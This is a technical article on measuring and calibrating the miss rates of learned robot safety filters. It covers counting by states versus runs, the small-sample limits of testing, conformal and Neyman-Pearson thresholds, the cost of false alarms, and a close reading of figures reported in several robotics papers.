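The false-negative rate can differ widely depending on whether it counts unsafe states or failed runs, where a run is missed only if the filter accepts every unsafe state in it. If the last 20 steps of a failed run are unsafe and the filter accepts all but the last, it has missed 95% of the unsafe states but no failed runs. The difference can also go the other way. Say a robot fails in ten runs. In nine of them it drifts off course through 100 unsafe states per run, and the filter refuses them all. In the tenth, an object slips suddenly after two unsafe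 states, both of which the filter accepts. The miss rate is then 0.2% by states and 10% by runs.

A false-negative rate computed over states also depends on which states the evaluator picks. For the cart whose real brakes are 20% weaker than the simulated ones, the filter wrongly accepts distances between 0.40 and 0.50 m at 2 m/s. The filter misses 20% of the unsafe states on an evenly spaced grid of distances, but half of all approaches end in a crash if the nominal policy keeps coasting.

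A test that scores only states also doesn't measure how well the filter judges actions, which is its main job. It would count the cart with good brakes as safe at 0.50 m without checking whether the filter blocks coasting there.

### How early the alarm must come

The cart needs 0.40 m to stop from 2 m/s, which it covers in 0.2 seconds without braking. An alarm less than 0.2 seconds before the collision is therefore too late to prevent it, but a rule that accepts any alarm before the failure still counts it as a catch.

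Farid and colleagues tested their predictor on a small drone that takes about half a second to stop. They note that because the predictor receives 20 images a second, it has to predict a collision ten images ahead. Their scoring rule doesn't require that much warning, but in their hardware trials the alarms came early enough to prevent every crash.

A stricter rule would count late alarms as misses. Suppose that in ten failed runs the alarms come 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds before the failure, and once not at all. Only one run has no alarm, but if the robot needs half a second to prevent the failure, the filter missed four of the ten. A mean lead time can't replace the full list, because the nine alarms average 0.52 seconds even though three of them come too late.

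### Where the labels come from

Measuring the false-negative rate requires deciding which cases were truly unsafe. For a simple simulated robot, a computer can calculate this. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that is given a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets swept into the wrong part of a table. The researchers first tested it on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they computed an accurate safety value on a grid.

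These labels are best-case, so they leave out failures of the backup policy. When Agrawal and colleagues started the learned backup policy from 250 truly safe states, it kept the car safe in 92.4% of them. Its failures in the other 19 would not count as misses.

For their real robot arm, which has no such grid, they measured how close the swept objects came to the forbidden area and how often the arm kept them out. These measurements show whether the whole system worked, but not how many unsafe states the filter accepted.

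The usual alternative is to let the nominal policy run and label the run by its outcome. The label applies only to that policy and doesn't show when failure became inevitable. If an arm makes a mistake at step 60 and drops a cup at step 80, labelling all 80 steps unsafe counts the filter's correct "safe" decisions in the first 59 steps as misses.

An evaluator can also take the labels from the filter's own margin function. The test then measures how well the safety function reproduces that margin function, and it can't detect any failure that the margin function labels as safe.

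### One error under several names

Researchers also disagree about which class is "positive", so a miss can appear in a results table as a false negative or a false positive. Agrawal and colleagues report a "FPR", or false-positive rate, of 0.082 for the simulated car without stating the positive class. Their other figures reveal it. Precision P is the share of positive verdicts that are correct, recall R is the share of positive cases the filter finds, and F is the false-positive rate. Together they fix the ratio of positive to negative cases:

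positives / negatives = P × F / (R × (1 − P))

With precision P = 0.977, recall R = 0.966 and false-positive rate F = 0.082, the ratio of positive to negative states is 3.6, so about 78% of the states are positive. "Positive" must mean safe, because the unsafe states cover at most 37% of the 3 m wide square in which the car drives. The forbidden area is a circle of radius 0.5 m, and the car drives at 1 m/s and can turn in a circle of radius 0.8 m. Even when it heads straight for the centre of the forbidden area, it can avoid the area by starting to turn about 1.02 m from the centre.

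The "FPR" is thus the miss rate, 8.2%, and the false alarm rate is 1 − recall, or 3.4%. Confusing the two matters most for a weaker version of the filter, which lacks a network that learns which differences between images matter. This version has a recall of 0.991 and an FPR of 0.480. A reader who took recall to mean the share of unsafe states caught would conclude that it misses 0.9% of them, when it misses 48%. This mistake is easy to make because Agrawal and colleagues do use "recall" for the share of failures detected elsewhere in the paper.

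| | Name for a miss | Name for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | False negative | False positive |
| Ahmed and Begum | False safe, false negative | False unsafe, false positive |
| Agrawal and colleagues, car results | False positive | False negative (1 − recall) |

### The figures for TAIL-Safe

Readers could take any of four figures as TAIL-Safe's miss rate, including the false-safe rate of 0.84%. All four appear in the version that Ahmed and Begum published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026.

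| Reported figure | What it counts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 116 of 118 caught | Failed runs, classified by the momentary score h | 1.7% |
| False-negative rate of 0.8% | Runs | 0.8% |
| False-safe rate of 0.84% | States, according to the appendix | 0.84% |
| 18,844 of 18,844 caught | Unsafe states, classified by the safety Q-function | 0% |

The top and bottom rows are compatible because they cover different functions and count different things. The 0.84% and 0% rates are harder to reconcile because both describe the Q-function's decisions on states. A rate of 0.84% would mean about 158 missed states out of 18,844, but the count is zero. The headline 0.84% may instead be a single missed run out of 118, which is 0.85%.

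The 0.84% probably comes from the same 270 runs as the full count, because the false alarm rate reported with it, 1.58%, almost exactly matches the count's 128 false alarms among 8,133 safe states. A different test set is therefore an unlikely explanation for the mismatch, although Ahmed and Begum say the 0.84% comes from held-out data.

Those runs may not have been held out. According to the appendix, WeightNet, the network that combines the three scores into h, was trained on 270 runs, 152 safe and 118 unsafe. The detection results have exactly the same split. If they are the same runs, the 116 of 118 figure is a result on training data, and the Q-function learned from labels produced by a network that had been trained on the test runs.

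The state labels also may not simply follow each run's outcome. If all 18,844 unsafe states came from the 118 failed runs, those runs would have averaged about 160 steps, but Ahmed and Begum give task lengths of 80 to 120. Unless the failed runs were unusually long, at least about 4,700 of the "unsafe" states came from successful runs. The labels may follow h instead. In a separate comparison on 480 runs, h alone scored a random safe state above a random unsafe one 99.9% of the time. Because h depends only on the present state, it could hardly do that if many of the unsafe states looked fine and failed later.

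A safety function exists to recognise states of this kind, which Ahmed and Begum call "deceptive" and tested separately. On these states, the Q-function's average scores for safe and unsafe cases differed by 0.93 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for h. If the scores follow bell curves, a random safe state outscores a random unsafe one about 74% of the time with Q and 58% with h. Looking ahead clearly helps, but 74% is still far below 99.9%.

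A low miss rate also proves little without the false alarm rate. The equal-weights version of h caught all 118 failed runs, two more than the trained network, by classifying every run as unsafe.

The lead time also has two reported values. The main text gives 8.2 control steps, or 410 milliseconds, and the appendix gives "23 ms before failure". At 20 decisions a second, a control step lasts 50 milliseconds, so an alarm 23 milliseconds ahead would leave no time for another action. The smaller number may be a computing delay mislabeled in the appendix, but it is described there as lead time twice.

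All of these rates come from the digital twin. For the real arm, Ahmed and Begum report no miss rate.

### What small counts can show

Even if one miss in 118 is the right count, the true rate is very uncertain. The exact 95% binomial interval runs from 0.02% to 4.6%. If the true rate were at the upper limit, one miss or fewer in 118 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, one miss or more would be equally rare. For two misses in 118, the interval runs from 0.2% to 6.0%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so the data can't show which of the two reported rates is closer to the truth.

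When a robot has no failures in testing, the trials can only set an upper limit on its failure rate. If it completes 50 real trials without failing, the one-sided 95% limit is 5.8%, because a robot that failed 5.8% of the time would have a 5% chance of completing all 50. That limit applies to each of TAIL-Safe's two real tasks. It covers failures per filtered run, whereas the false-negative rate is misses per unsafe case. Without the filter, the arm failed in 75 to 80% of runs, so perhaps 40 of the 50 filtered runs would have failed unfiltered. With no failures in those 40, the limit on the false-negative rate would be 7.2%.

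Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most robotics studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. Proving a low false-negative rate takes far more trials, and only the unsafe cases count.

| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe cases needed, with no misses | Runs needed if 1 in 5 fails unfiltered | Runs needed if 1 in 100 fails unfiltered |
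|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 295 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 | 299,500 |

A better nominal policy makes its filter harder to test because it produces fewer failures. Farid and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. If a policy succeeds 99.9% of the time, a meaningful guarantee may need a very large number of samples.

Counting states instead of runs gives a much larger sample but adds little independent evidence. Neighbouring states in a run are a twentieth of a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so a filter that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. If TAIL-Safe's 18,844 unsafe states were independent, catching all of them would put the miss rate below 0.016%. With 118 independent failed runs and no misses, the upper limit is 2.5%, about 160 times higher. Farid and colleagues avoid this problem by reducing each run to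 a single result, caught or missed.

Runs can be correlated too, if they use the same objects. Farid and colleagues also tested a robot arm in 30 trials per policy, using six sets of three mugs with five trials for each set. If the predictor always misjudges a mug in one set, the five trials with that set add little more information than one.

### Outcomes that the filter hides

A deployed robot could in principle supply thousands of runs for measuring the false-negative rate, but when the filter refuses an action, nobody finds out what that action would have done. Misses are still visible because the robot fails after the filter accepts its actions. Correct refusals and false alarms look the same because in both cases the backup policy takes over and nothing bad happens.

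Suppose that in a year of operation the filter refuses 1,000 actions, and 10 of the actions it accepts lead to failures. If 900 of the refusals were correct, the miss rate is 10 out of 910, or 1.1%. If only 100 were correct, it is 10 out of 110, or 9.1%. The log is the same in both cases. It gives a lower limit on the miss rate but no useful upper limit. Even if every refusal was correct, the filter missed 10 of 1,010 unsafe cases, or 1.0%.

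The log still gives the robot's failure rate with the filter running, which may matter more to its owner. But that rate also depends on how often the nominal policy brings the robot close to failure, so it can fall even if the filter gets worse.

The direct way to find out what would have happened after a stop is to repeat the run with the predictor switched off. Farid and colleagues did this with a drone, flying 15 trials among randomly scattered obstacles and 15 with further obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. The predictor stopped the drone 14 times. On the repeat flights, the drone got through 3 times and crashed 11 times, so labeling the stops this way resulted in 11 crashes. In close cases, a small difference in the drone's motion between the two flights could also change the label.

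In the robot arm experiment, the task was to pick up a mug, and each trial continued after an alarm. The experiment tested three policies of different quality. A trial counted as a failure if the arm didn't lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons.

| Real trials | Failures | Missed | False alarms | Total error | Guaranteed limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, scattered obstacles | 2 of 15 | 0 | 1 | 6.7% | 12.8% |
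| Drone, hidden obstacles | 9 of 15 | 0 | 2 | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Arm, best policy | 4 of 30 | 0 | 2 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Arm, middle policy | 7 of 30 | 1 | 3 | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| Arm, worst policy | 12 of 30 | 1 | 3 | 13.3% | 14.2% |

(The 12 failures in the last row assume 11 correct alarms, the only number that makes the four outcomes add up to 30.)

The drone predictor missed none of 11 failures, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 24%. The arm's predictors missed 2 of 23, or 8.7%, with an interval from 1% to 28%. These trials show that the predictors work on real hardware but give only a very rough estimate of the miss rate.

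The guaranteed limits come from simulation. They use a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits how much worse a trained predictor can be on new environments than on its training environments:

true error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )

N is the number of training environments, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. KL measures how far training has moved the predictor from its starting version. If KL is 0 and δ is 5%, the added term is 2 percentage points with 10,000 environments and 30 points with 30. A useful bound therefore needs thousands of environments. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments for the drone's bound and 5,000 for the arm's.

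The bound applies to real trials only if the real environments are statistically similar to the simulated ones. In the arm's middle setting, the real error slightly exceeded the limit, which Farid and colleagues attribute to the small number of trials and to differences between real and simulated camera images. The limits in the table cover misses and false alarms combined. Another version of the theorem bounds each type of error separately, but the number of examples from the rarer class determines how tight those bounds can be.

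### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Newer methods use real trials to correct a simulated estimate. The one that Badithela and colleagues use, prediction-powered inference, requires some paired trials, in which the evaluator runs the real robot and then recreates the same objects and positions in the simulator. With Y for a real outcome and f for a simulated one, the estimate is:

average f over N simulated trials + average (Y − f) over n paired trials

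Suppose the simulated robot fails in 21% of 5,000 trials. In 100 paired trials, the real robot fails 30 times and the simulated one 20 times, so the simulator underestimates the failure rate by 10 percentage points. Adding those 10 points to the 21% gives a corrected failure rate of 31%. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in 14 pairs, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 3.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 real trials alone. Matching that precision without a simulator would take about 158 real trials.

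The gain depends on how often the simulator agrees with reality in individual trials. Badithela and colleagues tested two robot-arm policies and needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials. They also describe a case where the simulator gave no benefit because it differed too much from reality.

Savings can be much larger for a measurement that varies continuously. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies the same idea to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired drives gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The simulated and real distances were almost perfectly correlated, and every drive supplied a distance. A missed violation is a rare yes-or-no event, so most drives would provide little information about how often it happens.

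Pairing isn't always possible, for instance when the real recordings come from an older version of the policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict real results from whatever data is available, including simulations, old logs and data from other robots. It then corrects the network's predictions using real trials that were not in the training data. The estimate is right on average even if the network is biased, provided the real trials come from the conditions in which the robot will work. In tests on driving and robot arms, the method reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running 62% more real trials.

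These three methods estimate a robot's average performance, not a filter's miss rate. An evaluator could adapt them by letting the filter record its verdicts without intervening, then estimating how often the robot fails and how often it fails without an alarm. The miss rate is the second number divided by the first. The real trials would still have to include failures.

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the correction, because that uncertainty depends only on the paired trials. Even if the simulator and the real robot agree in all 50 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of trials overall. At that upper limit, if the robot fails in 10% of trials and every disagreement is a failure that neither the simulator nor the filter recognised, the filter misses more than half of all failures.

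Evaluators can learn more from a small number of real trials by choosing them carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes methods for choosing which combinations of camera position, table height and object position to test next, with a limit of 100 real trials. To measure a miss rate, an evaluator could run more trials in conditions where the robot often fails, but would then have to correct for that choice. If half of the test trials use a high table but only a tenth of the robot's real work does, each high-table trial should count one-ninth as much as each other trial.

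## What does a lower false-negative rate cost?

A developer can always lower a filter's miss rate by making the filter stricter, but this also blocks more safe actions. The increase depends on how well the filter's scores separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

### Moving the threshold

At 2 m/s, coasting has a true Q-value of −0.10 when the cart is 0.50 m from the wall and +0.10 when it is 0.70 m away. Suppose the errors in the network's estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The filter blocks coasting whenever the estimate is below a threshold.

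| Threshold | Unsafe coasting accepted (0.50 m) | Safe coasting refused (0.70 m) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% |
| +0.10 | 2.3% | 50% |
| +0.20 | 0.1% | 84% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to +0.20 cuts misses more than a hundredfold, but the filter then refuses 84% of safe coasting instead of 16%. Only a more accurate score improves both rates. If the network's errors were half as large, both rates would be 2.3% at a threshold of 0. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that the overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe cases limits what any threshold can achieve, even with unlimited data for choosing it.

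### When is a refusal worth its cost?

One way to choose the threshold is to put a price on each error. Let p be the probability that a proposed action leads to failure. Accepting the action has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Refusing it wastes something only if the action was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_refusal. Refusing is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_refusal

which is the same as

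p > C_refusal / (C_refusal + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The filter should then refuse an action that is 99.8% likely to be safe. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data with one rare class, gives the same formula. Farid and colleagues set a similar preference through the class weights they use in training. Their example weights of 0.7 for misses and 0.3 for false alarms correspond to refusing when p is above 30%.

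The rule requires a probability, but a Q-value is usually a distance or a score. Converting it to a probability requires knowing how common unsafe actions are. Suppose the cart meets only the two situations in the table, and 1 in 1,000 is the unsafe one. An estimate of exactly 0 is equally likely in both, so it leaves p at 0.1%, almost exactly the limit. The best threshold is therefore 0, and the filter misses 16% of unsafe actions even though each miss counts as 1,000 times worse than a false alarm. If 1 in 10 situations were unsafe, the best threshold would be about +0.24, and the filter would miss only 0.04% of unsafe actions but refuse 91% of safe ones.

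### When unsafe actions are rare

Most robots propose far more safe actions than unsafe ones, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter has the miss rate of 0.84% and false alarm rate of 1.58% that Ahmed and Begum report for TAIL-Safe in simulation. In a million decisions, it would produce these outcomes:

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
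|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 992 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Safe actions | 15,784 | 983,216 | 999,000 |

Only about 6% of the refusals are correct. In the simulated test, more than 99% were, because about 70% of the test states were unsafe. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of situations has changed. (In practice the false alarm rate could change too, since everyday states may be easier or harder to classify than those in the test.)

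At 20 decisions a second, a million decisions take about 14 hours. The false alarms would average 19 a minute over that time, although they tend to come in bursts.

These refusals can still be worthwhile. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter's errors are as bad as about 24,000 false alarms, while running without a filter is as bad as a million. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, perhaps because the worst outcome is a dropped sweet, the filter's errors are as bad as about 15,900 false alarms and running without it is as bad as 10,000, so it would be better not to use the filter. With these error rates, the filter is worth using only if a miss is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

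Making the filter strict enough to halve its miss rate would prevent about 4 misses per million decisions. If that raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, the filter would also refuse about 10,000 more safe actions in those million decisions, or roughly 2,400 for each miss prevented. The change would not be worth it if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Fixing the miss rate instead

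It is hard to say how many needless stops are worth accepting to prevent one injury. A developer can avoid the question by setting the highest acceptable miss rate and then tuning the filter to refuse as few safe actions as possible within that limit. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification.

For the cart, limiting the miss rate to 2% puts the threshold at about +0.105, and the filter refuses 52% of safe coasting. This threshold doesn't depend on how common unsafe actions are, whereas the cost rule becomes stricter as they become more common. A fixed miss rate is easier to state and check, but it can be much stricter or looser than the costs justify.

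Setting a filter's threshold so that it misses 5% of a sample of failures does not reliably keep the true miss rate below 5%, because a threshold fitted to a random sample is too loose about as often as it is too strict. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each. Only about half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which split the data into five parts and averaged the error over them, did no better.

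### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal calibration corrects for the small sample by choosing a slightly stricter threshold. It needs a danger score, which is higher for more dangerous actions. A Q-value with its sign reversed will do. The procedure for a miss rate of at most δ is as follows:

1. Finish training the filter, then collect n unsafe cases that played no part in the training.
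2. Compute the danger score of each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate δ(n + 1) and drop any fraction to get a whole number, k.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse every action that scores at or above it.

With 99 failures and a limit of 5%, δ(n + 1) is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-smallest score. The filter would have accepted four of the 99 recorded failures.

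The guarantee follows from counting ranks. A new unsafe case adds one score to the 99 old ones. If the new case is the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter misses the case only if its score is below the fifth-smallest old score. Its score must then have one of the five lowest ranks, which has a 5 in 100 chance. This holds regardless of how good the score is.

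The smallest possible k is 1, so δ(n + 1) must be at least 1. This sets a minimum number of failures:

n ≥ 1/δ − 1

Limiting the false-negative rate to 5% requires 19 real failures, limiting it to 1% requires 99, and limiting it to 0.1% requires 999. If one run in a hundred ends in failure, collecting 99 failures takes about 9,900 runs.

With fewer failures than the minimum, a filter can keep the guarantee only by refusing some actions regardless of their score. Luo and colleagues prove that, with n failures and a limit of δ on the false-negative rate, a warning system that uses only the ranking of scores must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (n + 1)δ of safe cases. With nine failures and a limit of 5%, that is at least half of them.

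### An average over calibrations

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of failures the developer might have collected. With 19 failures, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, so a single unusual failure determines it. The true miss rate will be above 5% in about 38% of such calibrations and above 10% in about 14%. With 99 failures and the same 5% limit, the chance of a miss rate above 10% falls to about 2.5%.

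A developer who wants to be confident in one threshold needs more failures. Tong and colleagues calculate the chance that a threshold's false-negative rate exceeds the limit, and choose a threshold that makes this chance small. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this requires a minimum number of held-out failures. If the filter refuses everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of n held-out failures, the chance of exceeding a limit of δ is (1 − δ)ⁿ.

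| Limit on the miss rate | Failures needed for the average guarantee | Failures needed for 95% confidence in one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column is also the number of unsafe cases a filter must catch without a miss to prove the same miss rate in a test. This proof is a stronger guarantee than conformal calibration gives, and for a 5% limit it takes 59 failures by exact calculation, about three times the conformal minimum. Luo and colleagues argue that conformal calibration needs far fewer examples than the stronger guarantee, but their formula uses a loose general-purpose bound, which raises the requirement to about 600 failures, or about thirty times the conformal minimum.

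The limit also applies to each unsafe action separately. If a filter misses 2% of unsafe actions and checks 50 unrelated ones, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one.

### Which failures count?

The rank argument requires the old failures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the sequence. Independent failures from the same robot, policy and surroundings are exchangeable, but successive moments of one failed run are not, so a developer should take only one case from each run.

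Failures from simulation don't meet the condition when the simulator differs from reality. For the cart whose real brakes are weaker than its simulated ones, the simulated failures at 2 m/s all start within 0.40 m of the wall. If they are spread evenly over that distance, a 5% limit on misses makes the filter reject any state within 0.38 m. The real cart can't stop from anywhere within 0.50 m, so the filter misses every unsafe state between 0.38 and 0.50 m. If the real unsafe states are also spread evenly, the true miss rate is 24%. More simulated failures would make the threshold estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

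Failures from a different policy can be misleading in the same way. One policy may drop cups because it grips them badly, while its replacement grips well but moves too fast. The filter's scores on the old policy's bad grips are little help in predicting how it will score the new policy's failures.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, put a limit on the damage. They measure the difference between old and new failures by d, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups give to any event. With N old failures, the miss rate can rise by at most

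N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

With 25 failures, a limit of 5% and a d of 0.10, the miss rate could be as high as 23%. In practice the rate may be much lower, and developers seldom know d.

In their simulated drone experiment, covering every kind of failure in the calibration data mattered more than matching how often each kind occurs. The drone could hit pillars on either side of a room. When all 25 calibration failures came from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter of the failures came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% however the mix of test flights shifted.

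The number of safe cases doesn't matter, because only unsafe cases determine the threshold. A developer can therefore look for failures deliberately, as long as the search doesn't favour some kinds of failure over others. A developer can also adjust the threshold while the robot works, but this gives a different guarantee, on the long-run average of errors.

### Warnings from about 50 dangerous situations

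Luo and colleagues were early to apply conformal calibration to robot warning systems. One of their systems warns a driver when another vehicle is about to get too close. An existing prediction program forecasts where surrounding vehicles will go. The system's score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, with vehicles straight ahead counted as closer than those to the side.

The tests used two collections of recorded drives. About 50 to 70 dangerous situations from the first and about 50 from the second set the threshold. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the guaranteed limit. On the first collection, the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

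The second system predicts whether a robot gripper will fail to pick up an object, using an existing network's estimate of the chance of a successful grasp. On synthetic objects, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% raised the share of good grasps that triggered false alarms from 4% to 11%.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's score with random numbers. The miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the system raised an alarm for 90 to 95% of good grasps. A guaranteed miss rate is no evidence that a filter can recognise danger, because a filter with an uninformative score can still meet the limit by flagging nearly everything.

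The researchers also checked whether misses come in clusters, which the guarantee allows. Only the average miss rate matters to a driver who meets a single dangerous situation, but a company whose whole fleet uses the same threshold could see many misses at once. For a 6% limit on the second collection of drives, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across the 100 divisions, which Luo and colleagues describe as very low. But that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a miss rate of 2% or 10% from a single calibration would not be unusual. With so few dangerous situations, chance alone would produce much of this spread, so it isn't evidence of strong clustering.

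### Learning from 25 stopped flights

Feldman and colleagues use the same few failures to build the warning system and to calibrate it. A person watches the robot, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an example of danger.

The warning system treats a new state as dangerous if it is within a cutoff distance of one of these examples. To set the cutoff, the system measures the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour among the others. With 25 examples and a 20% limit on misses, the cutoff is the 21st-smallest of these 25 distances. A refined version also subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduced false alarms in tests.

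Most classifiers would need separate failures for training and calibration. Feldman and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on 15 of the 25 failures and held back 10 for calibration. With those 10, the lowest limit on the miss rate that they could guarantee was 9%. The nearest-neighbour method used all 25 failures and could guarantee a limit of 4%. At equal miss rates, the two methods produced similar numbers of false alarms.

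The team tried the method on three drone tasks:

| Task | Labelled failures | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a room with obstacles unknown to the controller | 25 | Simulated flights, with collisions labelled automatically |
| Flying through a gate using camera images | 45 among 200 flights, of which 30 at a time set the threshold | Simulated flights, labelled by a person |
| Flying more cautiously around furniture | 52 among 100 flights | Simulated flights labelled by a person, then 30 real flights |

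In the gate task, the average miss rate stayed within every limit tested. But the guarantee is about matching the person's judgement, and a warning counts as a catch even if it comes only at the moment the person would have stopped the flight. To get a usefully early warning, either the person has to stop flights early or the developer has to label a state from several steps before the failure.

The first task also tested how the drone should respond to a warning. The original controller collided in 52% of flights, and simply forbidding it to enter the dangerous region reduced this only to 32%. The drone took new routes, and its remaining collisions happened at the corners of obstacles, outside the region, where the warning system by construction misses every failure.

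The better method let the original controller fly the drone until its planned path entered the dangerous region, then steered the drone toward a previously recorded safe flight. Until the warning, the drone flew exactly as it had during calibration, so the guarantee still applied. With a 10% limit on misses, collisions fell from 52% to 14% of 50 flights. If every warning had led to a rescue, the expected rate would have been about 5% (10% of 52%). Averaged over 20 repetitions with new data, the collision rate was close to that 5%.

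For the real flights, the team set the limit at 9.6%, aiming for a 5% failure rate. The drone avoided the behaviour the person had objected to, such as flying under a ladder. Its danger score occasionally crossed the threshold, which never happened in simulation with the same controller. Feldman and colleagues suggest the sim-to-real gap may explain the difference. The 30 flights were too few to test a 5% failure rate, and all the calibration failures were simulated.

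### When the latent leaves out the hazard

Two filters with the same miss rate can refuse very different numbers of safe actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, traces part of the difference to the latent representation the filter uses. If a safe action and an unsafe one have the same representation, the filter must accept both or refuse both.

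Two recorded latents are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers sort similar latents and actions into groups called cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe action. Consider this small example:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Cells B and C both contain unsafe actions, and together they hold 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both cells to avoid every miss, and refusing only those two is enough. The overlap is therefore the lowest false alarm rate at which such a filter misses nothing. The same argument works for any number of cells. The example also shows how eliminating the last few misses can add the most false alarms. Refusing only C would catch 20 of the 21 unsafe actions and refuse 10%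 of the safe ones. Catching the last unsafe action means also refusing B, which contains another 30% of the safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. A block sits in a different place in each episode, and only the camera images show where it is. The backup policy brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

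They compared three latents. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from a similar model also trained to predict the labels. The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller network trained only on the labels. They trained a classifier for each latent and calibrated it to miss 2% of hazards. The calibration used one hazard from each of 598 episodes, so the threshold was the 11th-smallest score.

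| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached (72% without a filter) | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap because they could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss a few violations. The overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells lowered it to 84–86% for the planner latent and 37% for the safety latent. The overlap is therefore more useful for comparing latents than for predicting how many actions a filter will refuse.

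The cost of fewer misses rose steeply for every latent, but the safety latent kept it much lower at strict limits:

| Limit on misses | Safe actions refused, planner latent | Safe actions refused, safety latent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

Missing information explains only part of this difference. The same kind of classifier, trained on the exact positions of the ball and block, had all the relevant information but still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% limit, more than the filter on the safety latent. Training a network on the labels apparently also arranged the information so that a small classifier could use it more easily.

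Refusals often left the robot stuck. When the goal was reachable, this happened in 61% of episodes with the planner latent and 22% with the safety latent. The cost rule assumes that every refusal is equally harmful, but here repeated refusals could stop the robot altogether. The ball hit a wall more often with the safety latent, in 6% of all episodes, compared with 1% with the planner latent and 37% without a filter. The 2% guarantee doesn't cover these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner chooses its actions differently.

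The filter on the planner latent accepted 1.8% of hazards overall, which was within its limit, but it accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The overall rate was low because most hazards involved walls, which the filter recognised well. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter on the planner latent gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the safety latent got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

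These results come from one simulated maze and one world model, and the researchers trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each. They show that an overall guarantee can hold even when the miss rate for one kind of hazard is much higher, but they do not show how often this happens on real robots.

A developer can guard against it by calibrating separately for each kind of hazard and using the strictest threshold. A 2% limit then needs at least 49 failures of each kind, and someone has to know which kinds exist. A filter that uses the planner latent would also refuse more safe actions, because it can't tell whether the block is there.

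## Can a few real failures correct the safety function?

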